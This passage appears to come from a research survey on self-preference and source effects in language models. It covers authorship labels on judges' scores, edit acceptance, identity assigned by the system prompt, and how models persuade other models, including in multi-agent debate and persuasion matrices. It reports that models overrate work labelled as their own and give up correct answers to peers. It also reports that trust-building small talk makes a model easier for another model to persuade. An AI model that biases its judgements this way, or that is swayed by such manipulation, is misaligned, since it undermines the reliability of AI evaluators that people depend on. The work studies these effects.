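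The comparison with the blind scores is slightly less controlled than the comparison between the two labels, because only the labelled prompt mentions that the selector had earlier picked these constraints as the most useful for writing one story. That extra information might shift scores, and might explain why Llama 4 Maverick's scores fell under both labels. It cannot explain the gap between the two labels, because it appears with both.

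Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on longer texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals on three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote all of them in a uniform style. This follows the advice to use one paraphraser for every text, although Haiku comes from the same family as one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7. The judges first scored the proposals on 10-point scales without labels. They then scored 85 pairs whose overall blind scores differed by at most half a point, this time with the same two kinds of label.

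The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It lowered feasibility by 0.116 and had no reliable effect on expected effectiveness. Actual authorship added only 0.011 to the overall score, and the matching was again meant to keep this difference small. The label effect was about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% in the story task. The drop in feasibility shows that the label does not simply raise every score. One possible reason is that judges rate proposals they consider newer as harder to carry out, though the experiment did not test this.

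It is unclear why the label works. Chae and colleagues suggest that a judge treats content differently once it identifies the content as its own, whether from a label or by recognizing it. This would connect their result to the correlation between recognition and preference that Panickssery and colleagues found, but neither experiment shows that a label and recognition work in the same way. Another possible explanation is that models take the phrase "your own selection" as a hint from the user that the selection is good.

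### Corrections that a program has checked

The originality of story ideas is a matter of taste, so a label could affect the score considerably. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) instead uses IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a certain word.

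Models wrote drafts, and the official IFEval checker identified those that broke an instruction. The researchers then produced small edits and kept the valid ones, which the checker confirmed had fixed a broken instruction without breaking another. Models had to accept or reject these edits as an editor would, without being told that a program had approved them. A model biased toward its own writing would reject valid edits to its own drafts more often than valid edits to other models' drafts.

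In this design, only the draft has a stated author, so the experiment tests whether a model keeps what it wrote, not whether its own arguments persuade it. Still, accepting an edit means giving up part of the draft, which is closer to changing an answer than assigning a score is.

In the first pilot, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku saw the same drafts and edits, and only one sentence changed, which told them that the draft was either theirs or another AI model's. They accepted 44.3% of valid edits to drafts labeled as their own and 43.5% of valid edits to drafts labeled as another model's. This does not contradict the label effect in the story task, because the pilot had only 35 edits to 11 drafts and a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points. Each draft also came with several near-identical edits, and in about half of their rejections the models objected that an edit repeated another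 one.

Guey and Bougault then replaced the label with real authorship in context. The model that had written the draft decided inside the same conversation, with the task and its draft still in view. A model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation, where the prompt called the text simply "a draft response". Each draft now came with a single edit. In a pilot with 27 drafts, authors and outsiders both accepted 84.0% of the edits. The full test had 85 drafts from four model families:

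| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejected | Outside model rejected | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 pp | −4.9 to +14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 pp | −17.5 to +19.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 pp | −29.8 to 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 pp | −53.8 to −7.7 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 pp | −12.9 to +2.7 |

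A positive gap would mean that authors resisted valid corrections to their own work. The overall gap is slightly negative and its interval includes zero, so the test detected no such resistance.

The rows differ widely because each author was compared with a different model, which had its own standards. The authors' rejection rates all fall between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the outsiders' range from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault conclude that Llama's gap of −28.2 pp comes mainly from strict outsiders. Another possible explanation is that the edits to Llama's drafts were clumsier and Llama was unusually willing to accept them. The design cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not measure how strict each outsider is with drafts in general.

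Guey and Bougault propose having every non-author model judge every draft, which would average out the differences in strictness. A fresh session of the author's own model would also help, because it would have the same standards as the author. Any remaining gap would then come from having written the draft in the same conversation.

The sample is also too small to detect a modest effect. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 pp. The interval around the overall gap extends about 7.8 pp on each side. Narrowing that to 2 pp would take about 1,300 drafts instead of 85, because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of drafts. More drafts alone would not remove the differences between outsiders. The models are also small or old, because stronger ones break too few IFEval instructions to provide enough faulty drafts.

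Authors gave a reason each time they rejected an edit. GPT-4o-mini classified 38 of the 39 reasons as objections to a flaw in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme, and one as a preference for the original. These reasons are weak evidence of motive, since a model that favours its own draft can still give a plausible objection to the edit.

This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that a model is lenient towards actions in its own turn. A model can overrate its work as a whole and still accept a specific correction, especially when the prompt contains the instruction it broke.

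### Changing who the reader is told it is

A label such as "your own" can only work if the model reading it has some idea of its own identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, manipulated that idea through the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation, while keeping the task fixed. One line told the model either its true identity or a false one. For example, they told GPT-4o, "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google."

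Most of the 72 experiments used word association. The model received a list of positive and negative words and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, next to each word. A model that paired its own name with every positive word and the other name with every negative word would score 100%, and a model with no preference would score 50%.

The idea came from a failed replication. In the ChatGPT web interface, GPT-4o scored 90% against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through OpenAI's API, which adds no system prompt, the same test gave 51% and 53%. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o often did not seem able to identify itself. When the researchers asked it which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.

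The table shows how strongly each model favoured its true name once the system prompt gave it an identity. Kingo is a model the researchers made up, so no real model could have learned anything good or bad about it.

| Model | Compared with | Given its true identity | Given the other identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
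| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

The preference followed the assigned identity, reversing in five of the six comparisons and falling to about chance in the sixth. The Kingo result also rules out reputation as the whole explanation, which Saraf and colleagues' design could not do.

The assigned identity also affected ratings on a 7-point scale. In one set-up, GPT-4o rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another. With its true identity, it gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When the system prompt called it Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The assigned identity significantly changed the relative ratings in eleven of twelve such set-ups, which covered job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Most of the differences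 were under a quarter of a point.

The models may have been playing the role that the system prompt gave them. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. This is weak evidence against role-play, because a model can play an unbiased ChatGPT and still pair that name with positive words. Another result is harder to explain as role-play: with no identity in the prompt, both models still strongly paired pronouns such as "me" with positive words and "them" with negative ones.

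No model in these experiments judged a text that it had written. The experiments show that models favour whatever the prompt identifies with them, but not that a model is more persuaded by its own arguments. Giving a model a false identity may also have less effect on newer systems. Without a system prompt, four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named their model family correctly in 319 of 320 replies, so a false identity would conflict with the one they give by default.

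### Crossing label and source when the outcome is belief

Using only truthful labels in a persuasion experiment would give a misleading answer. If every same-model argument were labeled "your own model" and every other argument "another model", the test would be like comparing only two of the four cells in the story experiment, 4.92 and 4.48. The difference of 0.44 would look like a strong effect of authorship, although 0.43 of it appears even when the label is false.

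The experimenter can avoid this by giving both labels to both kinds of argument and recording the belief shift instead of a score:

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{actual})$$

An unlabelled version of each argument is also necessary, because the same-model advantage is a difference between unlabelled arguments and none of the four labelled cells measures it. In this regression, β_A is the effect of authorship when the target reads that another model wrote the argument, which may differ from the effect when the target reads nothing about the author. The unlabelled arguments also show whether a label makes one argument more persuasive or the other less persuasive.

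In the story experiment, the label "your own selection" indicated both who had made the selection and that the judge had already chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that models stick to their earlier choices, so part of the 0.43 may reflect consistency with a supposed past decision. A persuasion experiment could avoid this implication with a label such as "another session of the same model wrote this argument." The system prompt should give the target the same identity in every cell, because Lehr and colleagues' results show that changing that one line can reverse a preference.

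Matching should use quality scores from uninvolved models or people, because the target's own scores would hide the bias, as they could have done in the labelled story test. It would also help to ask the target at the end of each session who it thinks wrote the argument. If it rejects a false label, the experimenter will find a small label effect that does not show how a target responds when it believes the label.

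The interaction between the label and the actual author would be the most informative result. Chae and colleagues found none, but they had removed the wording and reasoning that might reveal who wrote the text. If a true label persuaded the target more than a false one in a test with full arguments, something in the text would have to be supporting the label, such as a familiar way of arguing or premises that the target shares.

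## The same argument presented as coming from different kinds of speaker

Labels changed the scores that models gave to story ideas and research proposals. Four other experiments varied what a model read about the speaker and recorded whether it agreed with a statement, changed an answer or revised a judgement. Three of them come close to measuring belief shift, because the model had taken a position before it read the opposing one. The fourth measured agreement with statements the model was reading for the first time.

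### Agreement with no author named

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large as both writers and raters. Each model wrote 50 short paragraphs on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. The prompt asked for the right position to hold on the topic, so every paragraph argues for a view.

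Every model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a short explanation. One rating was blind, with no author named. In the other nine, the prompt attributed the same text to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models by name. The full set has 192,000 ratings.

Blind agreement averaged above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer, and mostly around 95%. Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with other models', while Grok 2 agreed about equally with all models' statements. Larger gaps appeared on single topics. The table shows blind agreement on how to structure a healthcare system, where Grok 2's statements received the least agreement.

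| Rater | Agreement with Grok 2's statements | Agreement with another writer's statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.5% | 95.0% (its own) | 6.5 pp |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 86.0% | 91.3% (its own) | 5.3 pp |
| Grok 2 | 89.8% (its own) | 94.8% (o3-mini's) | 5.0 pp |
| Grok 2 | 89.8% (its own) | 94.4% (DeepSeek's) | 4.6 pp |

Most of the apparent same-model advantage in the first two rows disappears when Grok 2's own ratings are included. Grok 2 also agreed more with o3-mini's statements than with its own, by 5.0 points. o3-mini's gap was 1.5 points larger than Grok 2's, and only that difference could come from authorship. For DeepSeek, the difference is 0.7 points. The policy in the statements does not explain Grok 2's low ratings either. Grok 2 and Mistral both argued for a publicly funded single-payer system, yet Grok 2 agreed with 94.2% of what Mistral wrote.

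The models disagreed far more about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek agreed 91.7% with its own statements, 86.6% with Mistral's, 82.9% with o3-mini's and 56.3% with Grok 2's. Grok 2's statements included open support for independence, so DeepSeek was probably reacting to the position. The same-model pair agreed most here because the two copies hold the same view, which is again the shared-knowledge explanation.

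Since blind agreement is already near the top of the scale, a label has much more room to lower it than to raise it. Because nobody asked the raters for their view before they read a statement, the ratings measure how a label changes agreement with a text, but not how far the text changed the model's view.

### "A model wrote this"

Labeling a statement as written by an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, compared with the blind ratings, but raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. All four changes are statistically significant, but each average is based on 4,800 ratings, so even differences too small to matter in practice could be significant.

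Some of the fall in agreement comes from naming any author. The label "a person" also slightly lowered agreement for the three models whose agreement fell with "an LLM", but it raised o3-mini's by 0.67 points. o3-mini's agreement differed by 0.07 points between the two labels. The other three agreed a little less with "an LLM" than with "a person", the reverse of what a preference for model authors would produce.

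Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested changed answers directly, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. One dataset has 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere. The other has 1,225 pairs of political figures, and the model must say which of the two did more good for humanity. The test ran in four steps:

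1. Ask the target a question in a fresh session with no system prompt, and record its answer.
2. Give the question and that answer to a second session of the same model, and have it write one message arguing for the other answer.
3. Show the target the message, let it respond, and ask the question again.
4. Repeat step 3 with exactly the same message, but with a different system prompt or an earlier conversation in place.

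Without a system prompt about the speaker, the three target models changed 36% to 78% of their answers on the yes-or-no questions and 23% to 61% on the political figures, depending on the model. Buyl and colleagues then added the system prompt "You are talking to another LLM." Averaged over the models, the share of changed answers rose by 1.2 percentage points on the yes-or-no questions, about 16 more answers out of 1,302, and by 1.1 points on the political figures.

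From this, Buyl and colleagues concluded that LLMs do not necessarily trust fellow LLMs more than other users. But no prompt told the target that it was talking to a person. In the comparison condition, the system prompt was empty and the challenge arrived in the user's turn. So the result shows that identifying the speaker as a model made almost no difference compared with leaving the speaker unidentified. The version published in 2026 drops the comparison with other users from its findings and leaves open whether LLMs favour other LLMs as an "in-group".

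Buyl and colleagues found that the same sentence had a larger effect in investment games, where the model decides how much of a budget to hand to a partner who may return more. When told it was talking to another LLM, the model invested 12.5 percentage points more of a $10 budget and 11.7 points more of a $1,000 budget, increases about as large as when the prompt described a long and trusting relationship. With a $100,000 budget, the increase was 3.6 points. A label that makes a model more cooperative may therefore do little to make it easier to persuade.

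### Friends and foreigners

The effects were larger when the system prompt described a relationship. The table shows the increase in changed answers for the same arguments, again averaged over the three models.

| What the system prompt said about the speaker | Yes-or-no questions | Political figures |
|---|---|---|
| Another LLM, with no further detail | +1.2 pp | +1.1 pp |
| An LLM the target has talked with many times | +10.3 pp | +5.2 pp |
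| A trusted confidant who knows its blind spots | +10.8 pp | +8.3 pp |
| A close colleague it trusts deeply | +17.4 pp | +10.9 pp |
| A more experienced LLM it is learning from | +20.0 pp | +17.1 pp |

Some of this is obedience, because the prompts also told the target how to treat disagreement. The experienced-LLM prompt gave the target "a strong desire to grow from their perspective", and the frequent-partner prompt said the target was open to persuasion. A model that follows its system prompt would give way more often after reading either one, regardless of how it judged the speaker.

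The effect of small talk is harder to dismiss in this way, since the small talk contained no such instruction. The persuader's model first exchanged three rounds of friendly messages with the target on unrelated subjects. Buyl and colleagues tried eight approaches, such as humour, compliments and offers of help. Each raised the share of changed answers, by 15.5 to 18.1 points on the yes-or-no questions and by 5.4 to 9.9 on the political figures. Scripted conversations, in which the experimenters wrote both sides, had a more variable effect, from 9.3 to 16.1 points on the yes-or-no questions and from −0.2 to 8.7 on the political figures.

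The label again made almost no difference in these runs. Small talk with no special instructions raised the share by 17.4 points on the yes-or-no questions and 7.9 points on the political figures. When the target was also told in its system prompt that it was talking to another LLM, the gains were 16.9 and 8.5 points.

Asking agents how much they trust their partner may not identify the most persuadable ones. Buyl and colleagues gave models an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure trust between close partners. Across all the ways of building trust, the rank correlation between questionnaire scores and persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13, so the approaches that made models report more trust were not the ones that made them easier to persuade.

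Nationality had the largest effects on the ratings in Germani and Spitale's study. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 on the three about international politics. On those three topics, it lowered Grok 2's agreement by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. The models' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek gave a statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that such a person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a defence of universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to an American.

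In these cases the rater seems to have judged whether the claim suited the speaker as well as whether it was right, so the size of a label's effect depends on how strongly the label implies a position. "A person from China" implies a position on Taiwan, but "an LLM" implies almost nothing about lockdowns or carbon taxes. The direction of the effect can also change with the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed 1.2 points more when the speaker was labeled Chinese and 1.5 points less when the speaker was labeled American.

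### "Your own model wrote this"

Two of the experiments labeled a text with the name of the model reading it. In Germani and Spitale's, a statement could carry a label such as "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China" whether or not DeepSeek had written it. Three of the four raters agreed significantly less on average when the label named them than in the blind condition, whether the label was true or false. The drop was largest for DeepSeek and Grok 2, while o3-mini agreed slightly more under its own name.

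Results on individual topics sometimes differed from the average. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% with statements labeled as its own and 94.5% to 94.8% when the label named another model. By contrast, DeepSeek's agreement with a Grok 2 statement on Taiwan fell from 50% with no label to 0% when the label named DeepSeek itself. Its explanation was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

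These labels do not clearly identify the author as the same model as the rater. The prompt gave a name and a country but never said "you", so the label works as a self label only if the rater can identify itself by name. GPT-4o often could not do so without a system prompt in Lehr and colleagues' tests. The country is also a confound, since DeepSeek may have lowered its agreement because the author was labeled Chinese. The One-China explanation fits a reaction to the country at least as well as it fits DeepSeek's bias against itself.

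Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, used more recent models and measured a different outcome. He studied TRUST, a system in which three LLM "advocates" score a political statement for its factual argument, its respect for others and its emotional appeal, each from −2 to +2. One advocate is critical, one balanced and one charitable. If their scores differ enough, each advocate reads the other two's scores and reasons in a second round, along with the names of the models that wrote them, and may revise its own.

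Dietrich measured how far advocates moved towards their peers by averaging their score revisions over all runs that reached a second round. He included only scores that had differed from the average of the other two advocates' scores, and counted a revision as positive if it went in the direction of that average and negative if it went away from it. For example, if GPT-5.2 first scored a minimum-wage claim 0 and the others gave −1 and 0, their average was −0.5, so a revision to −1 counts as +1.

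Three set-ups used one model for all three advocates (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2). A fourth mixed the three, as TRUST does in normal use. Each set-up scored 30 statements five times, with names visible and with names hidden. The narrower form of hiding removed names only from the second round. The wider form also removed the name of the fact-checking model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose notes the advocates read before their first scores. The table shows how far advocates moved towards their peers with names visible and hidden.

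| Advocates | Second round only: visible | Hidden | Difference | Both places: visible | Hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.220 | 0.230 | −0.009 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini | 0.407 | 0.425 | −0.018 | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| All GPT | 0.644 | 0.641 | +0.003 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.351 | +0.003 | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

The narrow scope comes closest to a test of "same model". In the second round, the advocate saw its peers labelled with its own model's name in the first three rows, and with the names of other companies' models in the mixed row. It moved towards its peers about as far in either case, and hiding the names changed almost nothing.

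Dietrich puts more weight on the wide scope, where the three single-model set-ups moved less when all names were hidden and the mixed one moved more. He argues that visible names strengthen the pull towards peers when every advocate runs the same model, and that hiding names in only one place obscures this because the two channels have opposite effects. The evidence for this is thin, and he acknowledges that none of the differences reaches two standard errors. The runs with every name visible had the same set-up under both scopes, yet Gemini's value rose from 0.407 to 0.469 between them, which is more than the effect he reports for Gemini. Only GPT's +0.087 is clearly larger than that kind of variation between runs.

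His explanation also fits that GPT result poorly. He says the fact-checker's name reinforces a shared identity among advocates that are all the same model, but the fact-checker was always Gemini. The largest change came from hiding a rival company's name from three copies of GPT-5.2, so a sense of shared identity can hardly be the cause. Even with all names hidden, GPT-5.2 also moved towards its peers far more than Claude did, probably because of what the peers had argued. The advocates' instructions to stay in role may have limited any effect of names.

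### The agent's own earlier answer against a peer's

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The prompt usually separates the agent's own earlier answer from its peers'. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, asked whether that separation changes the agent's final answer.

They ran five agents at a time, all copies of one model, and let each see one other agent's answer. They looked only at cases where the peer's answer differed from the agent's own. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switched to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeated its own. The two can add up to less than 100%, since the agent may choose a third answer. Δ is conformity minus obstinacy.

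A positive gap does not prove that the agent defers to peers, because it may already have found the peer's answer more plausible. Choi and colleagues separate the two with a simple model of belief. The agent holds some amount of belief α in each possible answer, and each answer it reads adds a weight *w* to the belief in that answer. The agent then gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. This leads to

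$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total belief}}$$

where the first bracket is what the agent already believed and the second is how much more the peer's answer counts because it is the peer's.

Suppose an agent has 5 units of belief in its own answer, 3 in the peer's, and none in any other. Rereading its own answer adds 1 unit to that answer, and reading the peer's adds 3 to the peer's. Both answers now have 6 units out of 12, so the agent is equally likely to give either and Δ is zero. The agent looks balanced only because its extra weight for the peer has cancelled its stronger initial belief in its own answer. If each answer had added 2 units, the totals would have been 7 for its own answer and 5 for the peer's, and Δ would have been about −17 points.

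Anonymizing the opinions gives that second number. The prompt lists "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" instead of "your most recent opinion" and "other agents' opinions", so the labels give the agent no basis for weighting them differently. The Identity Bias Coefficient is Δ with the usual labels minus Δ with anonymous ones, or 0 − (−17) = 17 points in the example. A positive coefficient means that the labels push the agent towards its peer, and a negative one means that they push it towards its own earlier answer.

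With copies of one model, the anonymous gap should average zero over many questions, because each copy is equally likely to hold the answer the model favours. The table shows Δ in percentage points, with labels and then without them, for graduate-level science (GPQA), professional medicine (from MMLU), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
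|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 → 2.6 | 15.1 → −15.7 | 26.1 → 0.9 | 16.9 → 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 → −8.2 | −8.2 → −6.7 | 3.6 → −6.4 | −30.2 → −15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 → 6.1 | 43.5 → 2.7 | 50.7 → −3.2 | 12.4 → −9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.8 → 3.6 | 60.8 → 2.4 | 39.2 → 8.1 | 3.6 → −5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0 → −3.6 | 23.6 → 3.6 | 18.0 → −6.9 | 19.0 → 11.1 |

In 18 of the 20 cases, the labels pushed the agent towards its peer's answer. The effect was strongest for Qwen2.5-32B on medicine. With labels, the model took its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, compared with 51.2% and 48.8% without labels. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, which leaned towards its own earlier answer in mathematics.

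The labels also did harm. Choi and colleagues counted how often an agent gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. For Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, removing the labels cut the first rate by 64.3% but the second by only 14.9%. In one of their examples, a Llama agent had correctly traced a baby's persistent diarrhoea to a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. A peer blamed fructose, although most of its own reasoning pointed to milk. The agent adopted the peer's answer only when the labels were shown.

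Some of what Choi and colleagues call identity bias could be compliance with the prompt. The ordinary version presents the agent's own answer as background, followed by instructions to consider "these agents' opinions" and provide an updated response, which reads like a request to take the peer's advice. The anonymous version presents both answers on the same footing. The theory also predicts gaps near zero after anonymization, but a few are large, including −15.7 points for Llama on medicine. In that example, the agent's own answer came first under both prompts, so if this order was typical, a preference for one position in the prompt could remain.

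Choi and colleagues report similar effects when the agents ran different models. They also report that the bias persisted with several peers and built up over more rounds. But the main results come from copies of one model, and neither label mentions a model. In those results, the agent's earlier answer and the peer's answer come from the same model, so the experiment compares the agent's own answer with another copy's. It cannot show whether an agent defers more to a copy of itself than to a different model.

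### How much each label tells the target

The four experiments ask about the speaker's identity with different degrees of precision, and this accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Experiment | What the reader learns about the speaker | Does it test "same model"? | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | That an LLM wrote the text | No, only "a model" | −0.9 to +0.6 points of agreement |
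| Germani and Spitale | Its own model's name and country | By name, mixed with country | Lower for three raters, slightly higher for one |
| Buyl and colleagues | That it is talking to another LLM | No, only "a model" | About +1 point in changed answers |
| Dietrich | Its own model's name, or other models' | By name | No reliable change |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether an answer is its own earlier one or a peer's | No, its own answer against another copy's | Less weight on its own answer in 18 of 20 cases |

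Telling a model that the speaker is a model changes its acceptance by about a point at most, in either direction. Dietrich's same-model result is also close to zero, while Germani and Spitale found that labelling arguments with the model's own name mostly lowered agreement. Neither result suggests that a model is more easily persuaded by an argument that carries its own name.

That contrasts with the story experiment, where judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Choi and colleagues' prompt identified the agent's own opinion just as directly, yet the agents mostly moved away from it. The difference may be due to the task, since the story judge rated a single finished story, whereas the debating agent had two conflicting answers and an instruction to update. If so, a model that overrates its own work when grading it can still abandon that work when another speaker objects.

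It is still unknown whether a model would resist an objection less if it came from a copy of itself. Buyl and colleagues' tests and Choi and colleagues' main tests used only copies of the target as persuaders, so neither allows a comparison with other authors. Germani and Spitale had every rater judge every writer's texts under every label, and their ratings are public. Żatuchin's equation for product descriptions could be fitted to those ratings with little change. It could separate the effect of a model's own name from the effect of its own writing, though only for agreement that starts near 95%.

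## Crossing every persuader model with every target model

An experimenter can compare copies of the target with other persuaders by having every model in a group argue to every model, including itself. The results form a persuasion matrix, with a row for each persuader and a column for each target. Each cell holds the average outcome for one pair, such as the share of questions on which the target changed its answer. The same-model pairs lie on the diagonal.

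A model can score high on the diagonal, where it tries to persuade itself, because it persuades most targets or because most persuaders can sway it, so a high score there does not prove a same-model advantage. The advantage is what remains after removing both effects.

### An invented matrix

In this example, each cell gives the share of questions on which the target changed its answer.

| Persuader | Target A | Target B | Target C |
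|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 28% | 32% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 24% |
| C | 28% | 18% | 27% |

The obvious test compares how often each target changes its answer after its own model's arguments with the average of its rates for the other two models. Target A changed its answer 43% of the time after its own model's arguments and 29% of the time on average after the others', a gap of 14 pp. The gap was 25 − 23 = 2 pp for target B and 27 − 28 = −1 pp for target C. Same-model authorship therefore seems to make arguments more persuasive to A but not to C.

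The same-model advantage is 5 pp for all three models. Their gaps differ because A is the strongest persuader, as the results for targets that wrote neither argument show. A's arguments persuaded target C 8 pp more often than B's did, and persuaded target B 10 pp more often than C's did. Without any same-model effect, A's arguments would therefore beat the other two models' by 9 pp on average, and subtracting this from A's gap of 14 pp leaves 5 pp. The other models' arguments were on average 3 pp stronger than B's and 6 pp stronger than C's. Adding these differences to B's gap of 2 pp and C's gap of −1 pp also gives 5 pp for each.

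Comparing targets along each row also mismeasures the effect of same-model authorship. Persuader A did 13 percentage points better with itself than with the other two targets, persuader B did 2 points worse, and persuader C did 4 points better. These differences are misleading because some targets change any answer more readily than others, and A is the easiest to persuade.

Both problems disappear when two models are compared in both roles. If the first letter is the persuader and the second is the target, then

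$$\text{Advantage}_{ij} = \frac{(P_{ii} - P_{ji}) - (P_{ij} - P_{jj})}{2}$$

For A and B, this is ((43 − 30) − (28 − 25)) / 2 = 5. Persuader A outscored persuader B by 13 pp on target A, but by only 3 pp on target B. The 10 pp difference includes both models' same-model advantages, so the formula halves it.

With only two models, the matrix gives the average of their same-model advantages but doesn't show which model has the larger one. Estimating each advantage separately takes at least three models. A matrix of *k* models has *k*² cells, and the adjustment has to estimate one overall level, *k* − 1 persuader strengths, *k* − 1 levels of readiness to change and *k* advantages. That leaves *k*² − 3*k* + 1 cells to test whether the adjustment fits, which is one cell with three models, 11 with five and 41 with eight.

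If the matrix is complete, the average same-model advantage needs no adjustment for strong persuaders or easy targets, because each model appears equally often in both roles. In the example, the diagonal cells average 31.7% and the others 26.7%, a difference of 5 pp. The adjustment matters for claims about a particular model.

### Strengths that multiply

The adjustment assumes that a persuader's strength adds the same number of points to every target's rate of changing its answer. A strong persuader might instead multiply that rate. In a second invented matrix, where neither model has a same-model advantage, persuader A is 1.5 times as effective as persuader B with either target, and target A changes its answer twice as often as target B.

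| Persuader | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 20% |

The formula still gives an advantage of (60 − 40 − 30 + 20) / 2 = 5 pp because the stronger persuader is also the easier target. If the two columns were swapped, making the stronger persuader the harder target, the formula would give −5 pp. Comparing ratios avoids the error here, since 60/40 equals 30/20. A researcher should therefore check that an advantage appears in both differences and ratios.

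### What the published matrices measure

Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, used an early version of this design with models that are now old. Each scenario offered two actions, neither clearly right. The target chose one, the persuader argued for the other, and the target chose again with the conversation in its context.

In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the target rated its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader argued for the claim, whatever its own view, in one message or in up to four. At the end, the target read the claim again and gave a final rating.

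Suttle and Lillis also crossed several writer models with many reader models in their main two-sided legal trial, where the outcome is a decision rather than a shift in belief.

| Study | Outcome in each cell | Models in both roles | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Average change, up or down, in the probability of choosing an action; share of decisions changed | 8 | 100 ambiguous moral scenarios, four-turn conversations |
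| Bozdag and colleagues | Change in agreement, adjusted for the starting rating | 5, with 4 newer models added later | 961 subjective claims and 817 false answers to factual questions |
| Suttle and Lillis, two-sided trial | How far each pair of advocates departs from winning equally often | 3 | 15 appeal cases, 1,200 arguments, 24,000 trials |

The teams built these matrices to rank persuaders and targets. Their findings about rows and columns show how misleading an unadjusted diagonal could be.

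In the moral scenarios, the targets differed far more than the persuaders. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choice in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. Comparing one persuader's results across targets would therefore make Claude 3 Haiku seem unusually good at persuading itself, when it is easy for any model to persuade. Comparing different persuaders on the same target would be safer, because the persuaders were similarly strong.

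Huang and colleagues' outcome measure averages the size of each change in probability and ignores its direction, so an unstable target seems persuadable even if it drifts away from the persuader's side. The choice of questions also matters. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the average change in probability was 0.49 on ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 on clear ones, so the clear ones leave almost no room for an effect of authorship.

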